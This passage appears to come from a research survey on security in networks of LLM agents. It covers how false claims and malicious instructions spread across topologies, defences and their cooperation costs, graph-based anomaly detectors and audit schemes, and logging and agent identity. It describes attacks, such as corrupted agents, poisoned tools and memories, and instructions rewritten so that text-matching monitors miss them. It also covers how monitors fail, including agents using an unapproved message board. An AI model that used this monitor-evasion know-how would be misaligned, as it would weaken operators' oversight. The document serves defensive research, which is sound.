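The attacker's position explains the results better. The second column of the table is inferred from the centrality values in the appendix to *NetSafe*, which match an attacker at one end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. The values for the star also match a wheel, in which the outer agents are linked to their neighbours on the rim. If the star was in fact a wheel, each outer agent heard from the attacker and two honest agents, whereas each honest agent in the complete graph heard from the attacker and four honest ones. The chain did well at least partly because its attacker could speak to only one agent. The ranking might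 have been different with an attacker in the middle of the chain or on the rim of the star.

The fall in accuracy also depended on the kind of claim. It averaged 18.2 per cent on facts but only 3.2 per cent on mathematics, where an agent can check an argument for itself. Prejudiced statements hardly spread. Adding honest agents did not always help. With one attacker in the star, accuracy on facts fell from 74.9 to 71.1 per cent when Yu and colleagues raised the number of honest agents from seven to nine.

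*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about chains. Faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in flat groups and 23.7 per cent in chains. The paper attributes the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same subtask and can reject one that differs from the rest.

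Agents in the *NetSafe* chain each started with their own answer and could hear from neighbours on both sides, which slows the spread of a false claim. In a linear workflow, each agent builds on what the previous one hands over, often with no independent version to compare it with, so every later step can depend on a false claim.

### Later tests of topology

Newer work has not produced a stable ranking of network structures. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* reports that Shen and colleagues (2025) found that moderately sparse graphs suppressed errors while still letting useful information through. This fits the idea that the best network has an intermediate number of links, but the grok-4.3 experiment found no such optimum.

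*Colosseum* (2026) shows that how severe an attack appears depends on which outcome researchers measure. In its test, agents scheduled meetings while several adversaries repeated the same lie about one colleague's availability. In most topologies, belief in the lie rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the group's schedule suffered less. When each adversary lied about a different colleague, fewer agents believed any one lie, yet the schedules were worse than under the shared lie. A monitor that tracked only how far each claim had spread would have ranked the less damaging attack as the more serious one.

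The broadest recent comparison, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), examines a different threat, in which a malicious user gives harmful tasks to a network of uncorrupted agents. It compares 13 arrangements of roles, topology and memory, mainly with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks completed by a single agent and by networks of specialised agents with private memories. In a mesh, agents deal with one another directly, without an orchestrator.

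| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Programming (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the most dangerous topology for browser tasks and the least dangerous for the other two kinds. The desktop ranking is uncertain because star and chain differ by only three completed tasks, but the other gaps are large.

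Hagag and colleagues attribute the browser result to what each agent could see. The orchestrator in the star split a request into single actions, so an agent told to click a button did not know why. Agents in the mesh saw the whole goal and refused more often. In programming, the chain ran from design through coding and review to testing, and a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. In a post of the same name, *Architecture matters for multi-agent security*, the researchers write that they still cannot fully explain why the effects differed between environments.

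Letting all agents see the full shared history did not reliably make the mesh safer. The mesh completed fewer harmful programming tasks (15.0 per cent instead of 20.6) but more harmful desktop tasks (18.2 per cent instead of 13.6).

The choice of model often mattered more than the arrangement of agents. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, completed at most 3 per cent of harmful browser tasks however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles, and no harmful programming tasks. For Qwen3-VL, a model with weaker safeguards, the browser rate rose from 9 per cent for a single agent to 40 per cent for an orchestrator with two specialists. Some of the large topology effects reported in the literature may therefore be due to the use of older or weaker models. Measuring success at ordinary tasks would not have revealed the added risk. With GPT-4o, the star completed more harmless browser tasks than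 the single agent did, and also more harmful ones.

### The multi-agent security tax

Defences against spread can also make agents less willing to work together. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents began a normal research task, one received an instruction to damage the laboratory. A run counted as a failure if any agent carried out the instruction. Peigné and colleagues ran 36 simulations for each of five OpenAI models, both without a defence and with each of four defences.

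Two of the defences were general safety instructions, which told agents either to be wary of suspicious messages or also to act against their spread. The other two, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request, in one version with a warning to its colleagues. To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues separately sent agents requests that were odd but harmless. The averages across the models were:

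| Defence | Runs without damage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and resist spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions raised protection by about 11 percentage points but lowered cooperation by between 26 and 35 points. In an extreme case, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, either instruction stopped all the damage, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with one and 16.7 per cent with the other. With GPT-3.5, the instructions led to more damage than no defence.

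The vaccines provided similar protection with no measurable loss of cooperation. The difference between 90.0 and 87.8 per cent is within the margin of error, so the better vaccine's advantage is in cooperation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the tax as a trade-off between stronger controls and performance. The experiment supports the narrower claim that some defences involve such a trade-off and that a test of security alone will miss it.

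Willingness to follow odd requests is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. An agent that refuses an odd request may still do its normal work well, and in a real laboratory the refusal might sometimes be right. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the whole system's results instead. They used only 12 malicious instructions and simple attacks, so an attacker who knew about the vaccines might get past them.

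In the laboratory, agents seldom copied the malicious instruction word for word. They rewrote it for the recipient, sometimes as a routine order that mentioned the usual safety rules. A monitor that searched messages for repeated text would have missed the instruction after a step or two. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate detector that looks for unusual patterns in the graph of messages.

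### Which topologies resist spread

No topology resists spread in general. The main comparisons disagree even about the two simplest shapes:

| Experiment | Source of harm | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, facts | One agent arguing for wrong answers | Chain | Star |
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | One agent arguing for wrong answers | Complete graph | Binary tree |
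| *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Faulty agents | Hierarchy | Linear structure |
| Hagag and colleagues, browser | Malicious user | Mesh | Star |
| Hagag and colleagues, programming | Malicious user | Star | Chain |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the harm starts and what the other agents know. A hub is dangerous if the attacker controls it or if it hides a task's purpose from the agents that carry it out, but useful if it is honest and compares several independent answers. *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (2025), which presents a model without language agents, also finds hubs beneficial. It defines misinformation as the gap between the true state of a system and what each agent perceives. An honest hub narrows that gap quickly, but the result does not apply to a hub that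 lies.

Extra links between agents expose more of them to a false claim but can also bring them more honest answers. The links help most when the agents can check the claim or have reached their answers independently. If all the agents use the same model and have the same blind spot, extra links mainly expose more of them to the false claim.

The shape of the graph is therefore a poor substitute for testing the network. Yu and colleagues compared their results with a standard measure of how efficiently a graph passes on information. More efficient graphs tended to do slightly worse on facts and much better on mathematics. An operator with ten agents can corrupt each one in turn, on the tasks the network performs, and find out where a corrupted agent does the most damage.

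Such a test, like the published experiments, shows cause and effect but is less informative about how often problems start. The attackers in these studies follow a script and often repeat their claim every round, whereas an agent that has made an honest mistake may accept a correction. Most of the runs are also short and use a fixed set of agents, and many use synchronised rounds, which remove differences in timing.

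Results from small networks may not hold for large ones either. In a complete graph of six agents, a single attacker supplies one in five of the messages an honest agent receives. With 100 agents it supplies one in 99, although no agent could realistically weigh that many messages every round. In a star whose outer agents aren't linked to each other, a corrupted hub supplies every message they receive at either size. The simulation by Gu and colleagues is large enough to study growth, but its random pairs don't resemble a company's workflow or a network that agents build for themselves. The seven laboratory agents could choose whom to message, but they could not recruit new members or set up a new channel. Agents that can do both may change the topology while an error is spreading, and none of these experiments measured the effect of such changes.

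## Detectors that look for anomalies in the interaction graph

To catch dangers that no rule covers, researchers have trained programs to find suspicious agents in the interaction graph. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary interactions look like and flags departures from them, so it relies on harmful behaviour being unusual.

### How GUARDIAN works

Zhou and colleagues designed GUARDIAN for debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It uses the time-unrolled graph, with one node per agent per round, and works as follows:

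1. BERT, a small language model, turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A graph convolutional network encodes each round. Each of its two layers mixes an agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, so the result carries information from up to two steps away.
3. A Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, combines the rounds so far into a compressed encoding Z of the current round.
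4. Two decoders try to rebuild the current round from Z. One rebuilds the embeddings of the answers, and the other rebuilds the edges.
5. GUARDIAN scores each agent by the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, and excludes the agent with the highest score from later rounds.

Z is too small to hold every detail, so the network learns patterns that many answers share and reconstructs unusual answers poorly. Using reconstruction to detect anomalies predates language-model agents. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its later defence with methods including DOMINANT, a general graph detector from 2019 that also relies on reconstruction.

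Training adjusts the network to reduce two losses. The loss for the answers is the average squared difference between each embedding xᵢ and its rebuilt version x̂ᵢ, over n agents:

L_att = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

The loss for the edges compares the adjacency matrix A with the probability pᵢⱼ that the decoder gives to an edge from i to j:

L_stru = −(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − Aᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

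For an edge that exists, the term in square brackets adds about 0.11 to the sum if the decoder gives the edge a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. The two losses are combined as L_rec = αL_att + (1 − α)L_stru, and GUARDIAN was most accurate with α between 0.3 and 0.5.

A further term, the information bottleneck, controls the compression:

L_GIB = I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y)

I is mutual information, as in the guessing-game study. The first part penalises details of the answers X that are kept in Z, and the second rewards information in Z that is relevant to the outcome Y of the debate. The full objective is L_rec + λL_GIB. In practice, Zhou and colleagues substitute the reconstruction loss for the second part, which leaves L_rec + γI(X; Z) with a small weight γ. GUARDIAN therefore needs neither the correct answers nor examples of attacks.

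Zhou and colleagues also present a flawed proof that the bottleneck limits the flow of information between agents and so prevents errors from cascading. The proof assumes that one agent's answer shares at most as much information with another's full answer as with a compressed version of it. Compression cannot add information, so the correct inequality is the reverse. The bottleneck also compresses only the detector's copy of the answers, while the agents still read the originals.

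GUARDIAN learns what is normal by training on earlier rounds of the same debate, leaving out agents it has already removed. This suits a debate on a new subject, but the earlier rounds provide very little data. If four agents start and GUARDIAN removes one after each round, three rounds contain only nine answers.

### GUARDIAN's results

Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on general knowledge (MMLU), competition mathematics (MATH), checking claims against evidence (FEVER) and facts about computer scientists (Biographies). They drew 100 questions from each set and ran every test three times, mostly with four agents and sometimes with three to seven. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 8B, all now old.

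The tests covered unprompted mistakes by the agents, one agent instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and messages falsified on the way to one agent. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for GPT-4o with one agent arguing for a wrong answer. DyLAN, a framework with no security defence, selects agents during the task and stops when they agree.

| Questions | Plain debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN, current round only | GUARDIAN, all rounds |
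|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.2 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| MATH | 45.2 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| FEVER | 22.2 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Biographies | 91.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.7 |

GUARDIAN did much better than plain debate on the first three sets, but at most 2.1 points better than DyLAN. Each figure is based on about 300 answers, so chance could produce differences of that size. Much of the gain over debate may therefore come from dropping agents and stopping early, which DyLAN does without looking for attackers. GUARDIAN's clearest advantage was on MATH with GPT-3.5 and no attacker, where it scored 56.2 per cent and DyLAN scored 40.8. On MMLU with GPT-4o and no attacker, GUARDIAN also needed fewer model calls, averaging 3.25 per question compared with 8 for plain debate.

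It is uncertain whether including earlier rounds helps GUARDIAN. With GPT-3.5 on MATH, the full version beat the version without history by 4.9 points with three agents and 6.9 with four, but with seven agents it scored 7.7 points lower (45.5 per cent against 53.2). These MATH results don't support Zhou and colleagues' description of GUARDIAN's performance as consistent across group sizes.

Zhou and colleagues also report how often the agent that GUARDIAN removed was anomalous, giving more weight to early rounds. The rate ranged from 67 per cent on Biographies to 95 per cent on FEVER, all with GPT-3.5. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well random removal would do. Plain debate with GPT-3.5 answered about 30 per cent of the FEVER questions correctly, so if a wrong answer counted as an anomaly, removing an agent at random would also have scored well there. They do not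 report how often GUARDIAN removes an honest agent when nothing is wrong.

GUARDIAN's graph stores each agent's answer but not the message as the recipient received it. Falsifying a message therefore leaves the edge unchanged, and GUARDIAN can detect it only if the recipient's next answer changes.

### Learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, uses supervised learning, whereas GUARDIAN is unsupervised. G-Safeguard trains a graph network on conversations with labeled attackers, then uses it to predict which agents in a new conversation are attackers. Wang and colleagues tested it against malicious instructions, corrupted tools and false memories, in networks arranged as chains, trees, stars and random graphs. They report that the trained detector works on larger networks without retraining.

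A detector trained on labelled examples can recognise a harmful pattern even when it is common, but it may miss an attack unlike anything in its training data. Realistic labels are also difficult to collect, since operators seldom know which of their past conversations contained an attack. Researchers therefore generate the attacks themselves, so the detector learns from their assumptions about how attackers behave.

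*INFA-Guard* adds a distinction between attackers and infected agents, which start with the right answer but adopt a wrong one without being under the attacker's direct control. If a defence removes only the attacker, infected agents can still pass the error on. In a test of tool attacks, the attack success rate by the third round was 30 percentage points higher when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents. For attacks on memory, the difference was 11 points.

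INFA-Guard describes each agent by the embedding of its latest answer, the change since the previous round and its average so far. A graph network then gives it two probabilities, P_atk of being an attacker and P_inf of being infected. Training penalises mistakes in both and adds a penalty for any agent that looks infected although none of its neighbours looks suspicious:

P_inf × (1 − highest P_atk among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P_inf among neighbours)²

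Suppose an agent has a P_inf of 0.9 and no neighbour has a probability above 0.1 of being an attacker or infected. The penalty is 0.9 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.59. If one neighbour instead has a P_atk of 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.007. INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of the agent it considers least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to clean the answers of suspected infected agents.

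The penalty makes sense if infection can only come from a neighbour, which the paper claims to prove. The proof assumes that the graph contains every channel. In the purchasing example, A can pick up D's error through the shared file, but a graph of messages has no edge from D to A. A would then be infected without having a suspicious neighbour in the graph, and INFA-Guard's rules would make it more likely to label A as uninfected or to flag one of A's visible neighbours. An agent can also change a right answer to a wrong one by its own mistake, which meets the definition of infection even though no other agent caused it.

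In INFA-Guard's own tests, with GPT-4o-mini in random graphs, tool attacks had compromised 67.5 per cent of agents after three rounds when there was no defence, 13.1 per cent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 per cent with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks the figures were 38.3, 18.0 and 6.1 per cent. When transferred to networks of 50 agents, the trained detector cut the share of compromised agents from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent. With another model, AgentSafe, a defence based on access controls, held tool attacks to 0.3 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for INFA-Guard, so the claim that INFA-Guard did best in every scenario is too strong.

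### Tracing contamination to its source

PropGuard tries to find where the contamination started and to undo it. A lightweight graph network first assigns each node a risk, using only the agents' answers. A small language model then starts at the riskiest nodes and explores a fuller graph that also includes what each agent received. At each step it adds a neighbouring node to the suspicious region or stops. Yan and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks. Its reward rose with the overlap between its region and the contaminated nodes, and fell slightly for each node added, so it learned when to stop.

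Another language model then judges each node in the region. PropGuard treats a harmful node as a source if no other harmful node leads to it. It repairs the sources, for example by deleting a false memory or calling a tool again, and reruns everything that depended on them.

If D writes a wrong price to the shared file, A reads it, and B puts it in the next plan, PropGuard should repair D's output and rerun A and B. If the record omits the file, A has no harmful predecessor and looks like the source of the error. Rerunning agents also doesn't reverse a payment D has already made.

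Yan and colleagues also tested the earlier graph detectors, which makes theirs the most useful comparison of these systems. They used GPT-4o-mini, three rounds and five kinds of attack. The table averages their results over the five attacks and gives the percentage of agents compromised at the end:

| Defence | Chain | Tree | Star | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 41.9 |
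| G-Safeguard | 20.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| GUARDIAN | 21.9 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| INFA-Guard | 19.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| PropGuard | 9.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 10.3 |

The three older systems performed similarly, each roughly halving the damage. GUARDIAN's model of time gave it no overall advantage over G-Safeguard, perhaps because three synchronised rounds contain little information about timing. PropGuard halved the remaining damage. Its exploring model, which Yan and colleagues trained only on random graphs, did about as well on chains and trees and slightly worse on stars. This is fairly good evidence that the model transfers to new topologies.

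PropGuard's advantage depends heavily on a detailed record. When Yan and colleagues removed the fuller graph and left only the answers, the share of agents compromised by tool attacks rose from 7.3 to 23.0 per cent, close to GUARDIAN's 22.3 on the same test. Replacing repair with removal of suspicious nodes raised the share only to 10.3 per cent. An operator who wants to improve a graph detector should probably start by recording what each agent received.

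### How far the results agree

INFA-Guard did much worse in Yan and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. With the same set of tool attacks, the same model, random graphs and three rounds, the share of agents compromised rose from 2.1 to 17.7 per cent under INFA-Guard and from 13.1 to 25.3 per cent under G-Safeguard. Both rose even though the attack was weaker in the second test, where it compromised 48.3 per cent of undefended agents instead of 67.5. INFA-Guard still did better than G-Safeguard, but both defences had a smaller effect than in the first test. In each test, the best-performing system was built by the team that ran the comparison.

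*CatchBench* (2026) independently tests simplified versions of G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN on failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent relying on outdated information. It points out that earlier evaluations of graph detectors did not focus on such failures, which matter for companies whose agents face few attacks but make many mistakes. Because the versions are simplified, a poor score would not necessarily mean that the originals perform poorly. Another benchmark, *MAADBench* (2026), covers anomaly detection in agent networks.

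### Where to spend a limited number of checks

The most thorough monitor would have a capable language model read everything, but this can cost more than the task itself. BRA-Audit, by Wang and colleagues, decides where to place a fixed number of such checks. In its graph of runtime objects, each output gets a weight:

weight = rounds since the last check of its producer × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

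An output's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all earlier outputs that feed into it without passing through a check. BRA-Audit places checks one at a time, each where it most reduces the total exposure of all outputs.

Suppose the purchasing agents follow their intended chain, from A's findings to B's plan, C's approval and D's payment, and each was last checked one round ago. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without a check, the exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 30. One check changes the total as follows:

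| Check on | Exposures of A, B, C, D | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's findings | 4, 3, 5, 6 | 18 | 12 |
| B's plan | 4, 7, 2, 3 | 16 | 14 |
| C's approval | 4, 7, 9, 1 | 21 | 9 |
| D's payment | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 30 | 0 |

BRA-Audit would check the plan. This also covers the findings, because the checker reads everything that led to the plan, and it protects the two steps that follow. The payment ranks last because no other step depends on it, although it is the only step that moves money. The formula measures how far an error can spread but not how much harm it does. BRA-Audit partly corrects for this by always checking the agent that produces the final result.

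With a fifth of the agents corrupted, the average score on a set of coordination tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.44. BRA-Audit restored it to 0.82. A system in which agents inspect one another throughout the task reached 0.84 but used about a fifth more text than BRA-Audit. On research tasks, with checks on 40 per cent of candidates, BRA-Audit scored 0.90, compared with 0.82 when the checks were placed at random.

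More checks also caused more false alarms. In runs without attackers, BRA-Audit raised none when it checked 20 per cent of candidates. At 40 per cent, it raised false alarms in 4.7 per cent of reasoning tasks and 6 per cent of research tasks, and at 100 per cent the rates rose to 12 and 16 per cent. The reasoning figures come from counts of 7 and 18 out of 150, so these appear to be rates per run, not per message.

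*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a sequence of checks. It first ranks agents by how many links they have, how often they lie on the shortest path between others, and how close they are to all other agents. Three small models, called sentries, then read the outputs of the top 30 per cent. If any sentry flags an output, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote whether it contains an error. If the panel finds one, MAS-Shield works backwards through the agents that contributed to it.

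In networks with six working agents, one of them malicious, attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on average, and MAS-Shield recovered 19.8 of those points. Without attackers, the sentries alone raised false alarms at a rate of 10.9 to 12.7 per cent, depending on the topology, and the second-stage panel reduced this to between 1.9 and 3.1 per cent. The sentries' rate is high because one objection is enough to raise an alarm. Three independent sentries that each wrongly object to 4 per cent of outputs would together stop 11.5 per cent.

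The paper claims that MAS-Shield reduces delay by over 70 per cent compared with a majority vote on every output. This holds only without an attack, where MAS-Shield adds 13.9 per cent to the running time and the vote adds 48.0 per cent. Under attack, they add 25.6 and 46.7 per cent, a reduction of about 45 per cent. The security argument assumes that fewer than a third of the checking models are compromised. All three sentries in the main tests ran on the same model, so an attack that deceives one may well deceive the others, as the paper partly acknowledges.

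The results for BRA-Audit and MAS-Shield can't be compared with each other or with those in the table of graph detectors, because the tasks, models and measures all differ.

### When harmful messages are rare

Harmful behavior is common in most of these experiments. One in four agents is an attacker in GUARDIAN, and one in five in BRA-Audit. In a deployed system, only one message in a thousand may be harmful, and most of the alarms can then be false even if the monitor had excellent test results.

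Suppose a network exchanges 70,000 messages and 0.1 per cent of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest:

- harmful messages: 70,000 × 0.001 = 70, of which the monitor catches 66.5;
- harmless messages: 69,930, of which the monitor flags 699.3.

The monitor raises about 766 alerts, of which about 67, or fewer than 9 per cent, point to a harmful message, although it classifies about 99 per cent of all messages correctly. If a quarter of the messages were harmful, as in some experiments, 97 per cent of the same monitor's alerts would point to a harmful message.

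Catching more of the harm would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 70 harmful messages would still be wrong in about 91 per cent of its alerts. The false-alarm rate is what matters:

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67 | 699 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 67 | 70 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 67 | 7 | 90% |

If MAS-Shield's two-stage rates applied to every message, there would be between 1,300 and 2,200 false alerts here. A person could perhaps review that many once, but not every day. Automatic responses would be worse, because the system would remove an honest agent or rerun good work after each false alert.

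Some tests cannot measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Like earlier work, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) always labels the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. This makes defences easy to compare, but in a run without attackers, all three labels would be wrong.

Combining alerts by agent can make them far more useful. Suppose the 70,000 messages come from 1,000 agents that send 70 each, and one agent sent all 70 harmful ones. The monitor flags about 67 of that agent's messages and, on average, 0.7 of an honest agent's. If the operator investigates only agents with at least ten flagged messages, the harmful agent easily passes that threshold and honest agents almost never do. This method fails if 70 agents send one harmful message each. It also fails if false alarms cluster on one honest agent, as they probably do when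 that agent has an unusual job. For example, the only agent that makes payments will look different from the others every day.

### When the unusual agent is the honest one

A detector that looks for outliers assumes that most agents behave well. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that an extremely compressed model can only rebuild every answer as the group's average. Four agents give answers that we code as 0 for the correct answer and 1 for a wrong one:

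| Group | Average | Error for each agent answering 0 | Error for each agent answering 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answer 0, one answers 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| One answers 0, three answer 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The errors are squared differences from the average. The detector removes the agent that is wrong in the first group, but it removes the only agent that is right in the second. The three agents left in the second group then agree perfectly, so the next round contains no anomaly. If the detector keeps training on the conversation, as GUARDIAN does, it learns to treat the wrong answer as normal.

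GUARDIAN's network is more flexible than an average and uses the edges too, so it will not always behave this way. But it has no outside information about which answer is correct. When every agent in a debate reads every other agent, the edges add little information because they are the same for all agents. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without conspiring. In July 2026, when many of OpenAI's agents used the same unapproved message board, an agent that stayed away might have looked like the outlier.

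Supervised detectors are less exposed to this problem because they compare agents with labelled examples. But if a majority does cause one to flag an honest agent, the detector's response can strengthen that majority. INFA-Guard would replace the honest agent with a copy of the agent it rated most trustworthy, which might add another member to the majority.

Harm from a single agent can also look ordinary. In one of GUARDIAN's examples, an attacker changes the year 2016 to 2015. Two long answers that differ in one digit probably have almost the same embedding, while an honest agent's answer in an unusual style may lie further from the rest. A detector can find the wrong date more reliably by checking it against a source than by comparing the answer with its neighbours.

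An operator can make the detector less dependent on the majority by training it on earlier runs that people have checked and keeping that reference fixed during a run. This requires some of the work that unsupervised detection was meant to avoid. The reference also goes out of date when agents receive new tasks, and a legitimate change of method will then look like an attack until somebody updates the reference.

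## What logs of working systems record, and tracing failures back through them

In the experiments so far, researchers built the networks, so they could record whatever they wanted. The operator of a working system has to reconstruct the interaction graph from logs, which developers mostly keep to find slow or broken software. These logs often omit what the agents said and which copy of an agent acted, and they tend to cover only one organisation's systems.

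### Spans and trace identifiers

Most tracing tools for distributed software record work as spans. A span describes one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and has a start time, an end time and an identifier. It also holds the identifier of its parent, the span that started it, and a trace identifier shared by all spans in the same job. When one program calls another over the web, it can send the trace identifier and its span identifier in a header, whose format the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised. If the receiving program copies the trace identifier into its own spans, an investigator can later join the two programs' records.

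OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the contents of spans, so tools from different companies can read the same logs. Its conventions for generative AI cover creating an agent, running it, calling a model and executing a tool. They include fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. At the end of 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, so field names could change. The project also advises against recording prompts and answers by default, because these can contain personal data. Unless the operator turns on that recording, the log may record that B called A at minute 3 but not what either wrote.

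Spans form a tree of calls, not a graph of information flow. If B calls A to get A's findings, the tree has an arrow from B to A, but the findings travel from A to B. An analyst therefore needs two edges, one from B to A when the call starts and one from A to B when it ends. Each span also has only one parent, so the tree cannot show that B's plan combined results from two agents. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans, but a developer has to add them. The tree also does not connect the two events when D writes to the purchasing agents' shared file and A later reads it.

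### What A2A and MCP carry and omit

Two protocols are common sources of records. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Both protocols define what the two sides send each other, but each side decides what to record.

An A2A agent publishes a card with its name, address, skills and login requirements. Each message has an identifier, and the receiving side gives each task its own identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". A2A is designed to treat other agents as opaque, so an agent doesn't have to reveal its reasoning, its tools or any further agents it uses. If a supplier's agent passes work to a subcontractor, the buyer's log may not show it.

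An MCP request names a tool and its arguments, and includes an ID that links it to the response. When a connection opens, the client gives the name and version of its software. In the November 2025 version of the protocol, these fields do not identify the running copy of the agent, the person it works for or its reason for calling the tool. Each MCP connection links one client to one server. If two agents write and read the same document through a server, each agent's log contains half of the exchange, and only the server's operator can easily combine the halves.

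### One task, three agents, two organisations

Suppose that B needs a price for 200 chairs and delegates the search to A. A uses A2A to ask S, a supplier's sales agent, for a quote. S looks up the price in a database through MCP. The two companies might keep these records:

| Event | Buyer's record | Supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
| B delegates to A | Trace 71, spans 1 and 2 | None |
| A asks S for a quote | Trace 71, span 3, message 7 | Trace 90, span 1, message 7 |
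| S's server opens a task | Task 42, from the reply | Trace 90, task 42 |
| S looks up the price | None | Trace 90, span 2, account "sales" |
| S returns the quote | Trace 71, task 42 | Trace 90, task 42 |

The chain first breaks when A contacts S. A's software sends trace identifier 71, but the supplier's system discards it and starts trace 90. The web standard permits this, and companies have good reason to do it, because accepting outside identifiers could let outsiders put misleading ones in the companies' logs. The two records share only the message and task numbers. The companies can match the records if both stored those numbers, but if A's software kept only the text of the quote, they have to compare times and contents.

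The trace can also break inside the supplier. When S runs its database tool as a local program, there is no web request, so there is no header to carry the trace identifier. S's software has to put the identifier in the MCP message instead, and the tool has to read it. If either step fails, the lookup is missing from trace 90. The database's own log records only the account "sales", which every copy of S uses, so if 20 copies were running, the log does not show which one looked up the price.

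If the quote is wrong, the buyer can trace the wrong number to the reply to task 42, but not whether the database was wrong, S misread it or a subcontractor supplied the number. Neither protocol requires the logical clocks described earlier, so the companies may also disagree about the order of events.

### Identifying the agent

An account name in a log, such as "sales", may not identify which agent acted. Some agents log in as the employee they work for, so the records look like the employee's own actions. Others share a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. A name such as "research agent" may cover many short-lived copies. An investigator may need to know the agent's design, which copy acted, the person or company behind it, and the permissions it had at the time.

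*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it, such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified for systems that can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes identifiers in a larger set of shared systems outside the agents, which would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Wibowo and Polyzos likewise count registering and discovering agents among the four foundations of an open network of agents from different developers.

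Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying agents and authorising their actions. Such a paper lists questions and possible approaches, and nobody can yet certify a product against it.

The main objection to identifiers is the risk to privacy. If a person's agents use the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine records of that person's purchases, medical questions and political interests. One response is to have the agents use a different pseudonym on each website, which the issuer links to the person only under set conditions, such as a court order. This protects people from the websites but not from the issuer, which would hold a very sensitive list of who is behind each pseudonym.

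Another objection is that small developers would have to pay for registration and secure credentials, while a fraudster could choose not to register. Supporters can reply that identifiers need not be universal, since a bank can require them only for agents that make payments. That would limit the cost and give honest developers a reason to take part, but a fraudster could still steal a registered agent's credentials. In the chair example, an identifier for the copy of S that answered task 42 would help the supplier find the right transcript without revealing the transcript to the buyer.

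### AgentSeer's action graph

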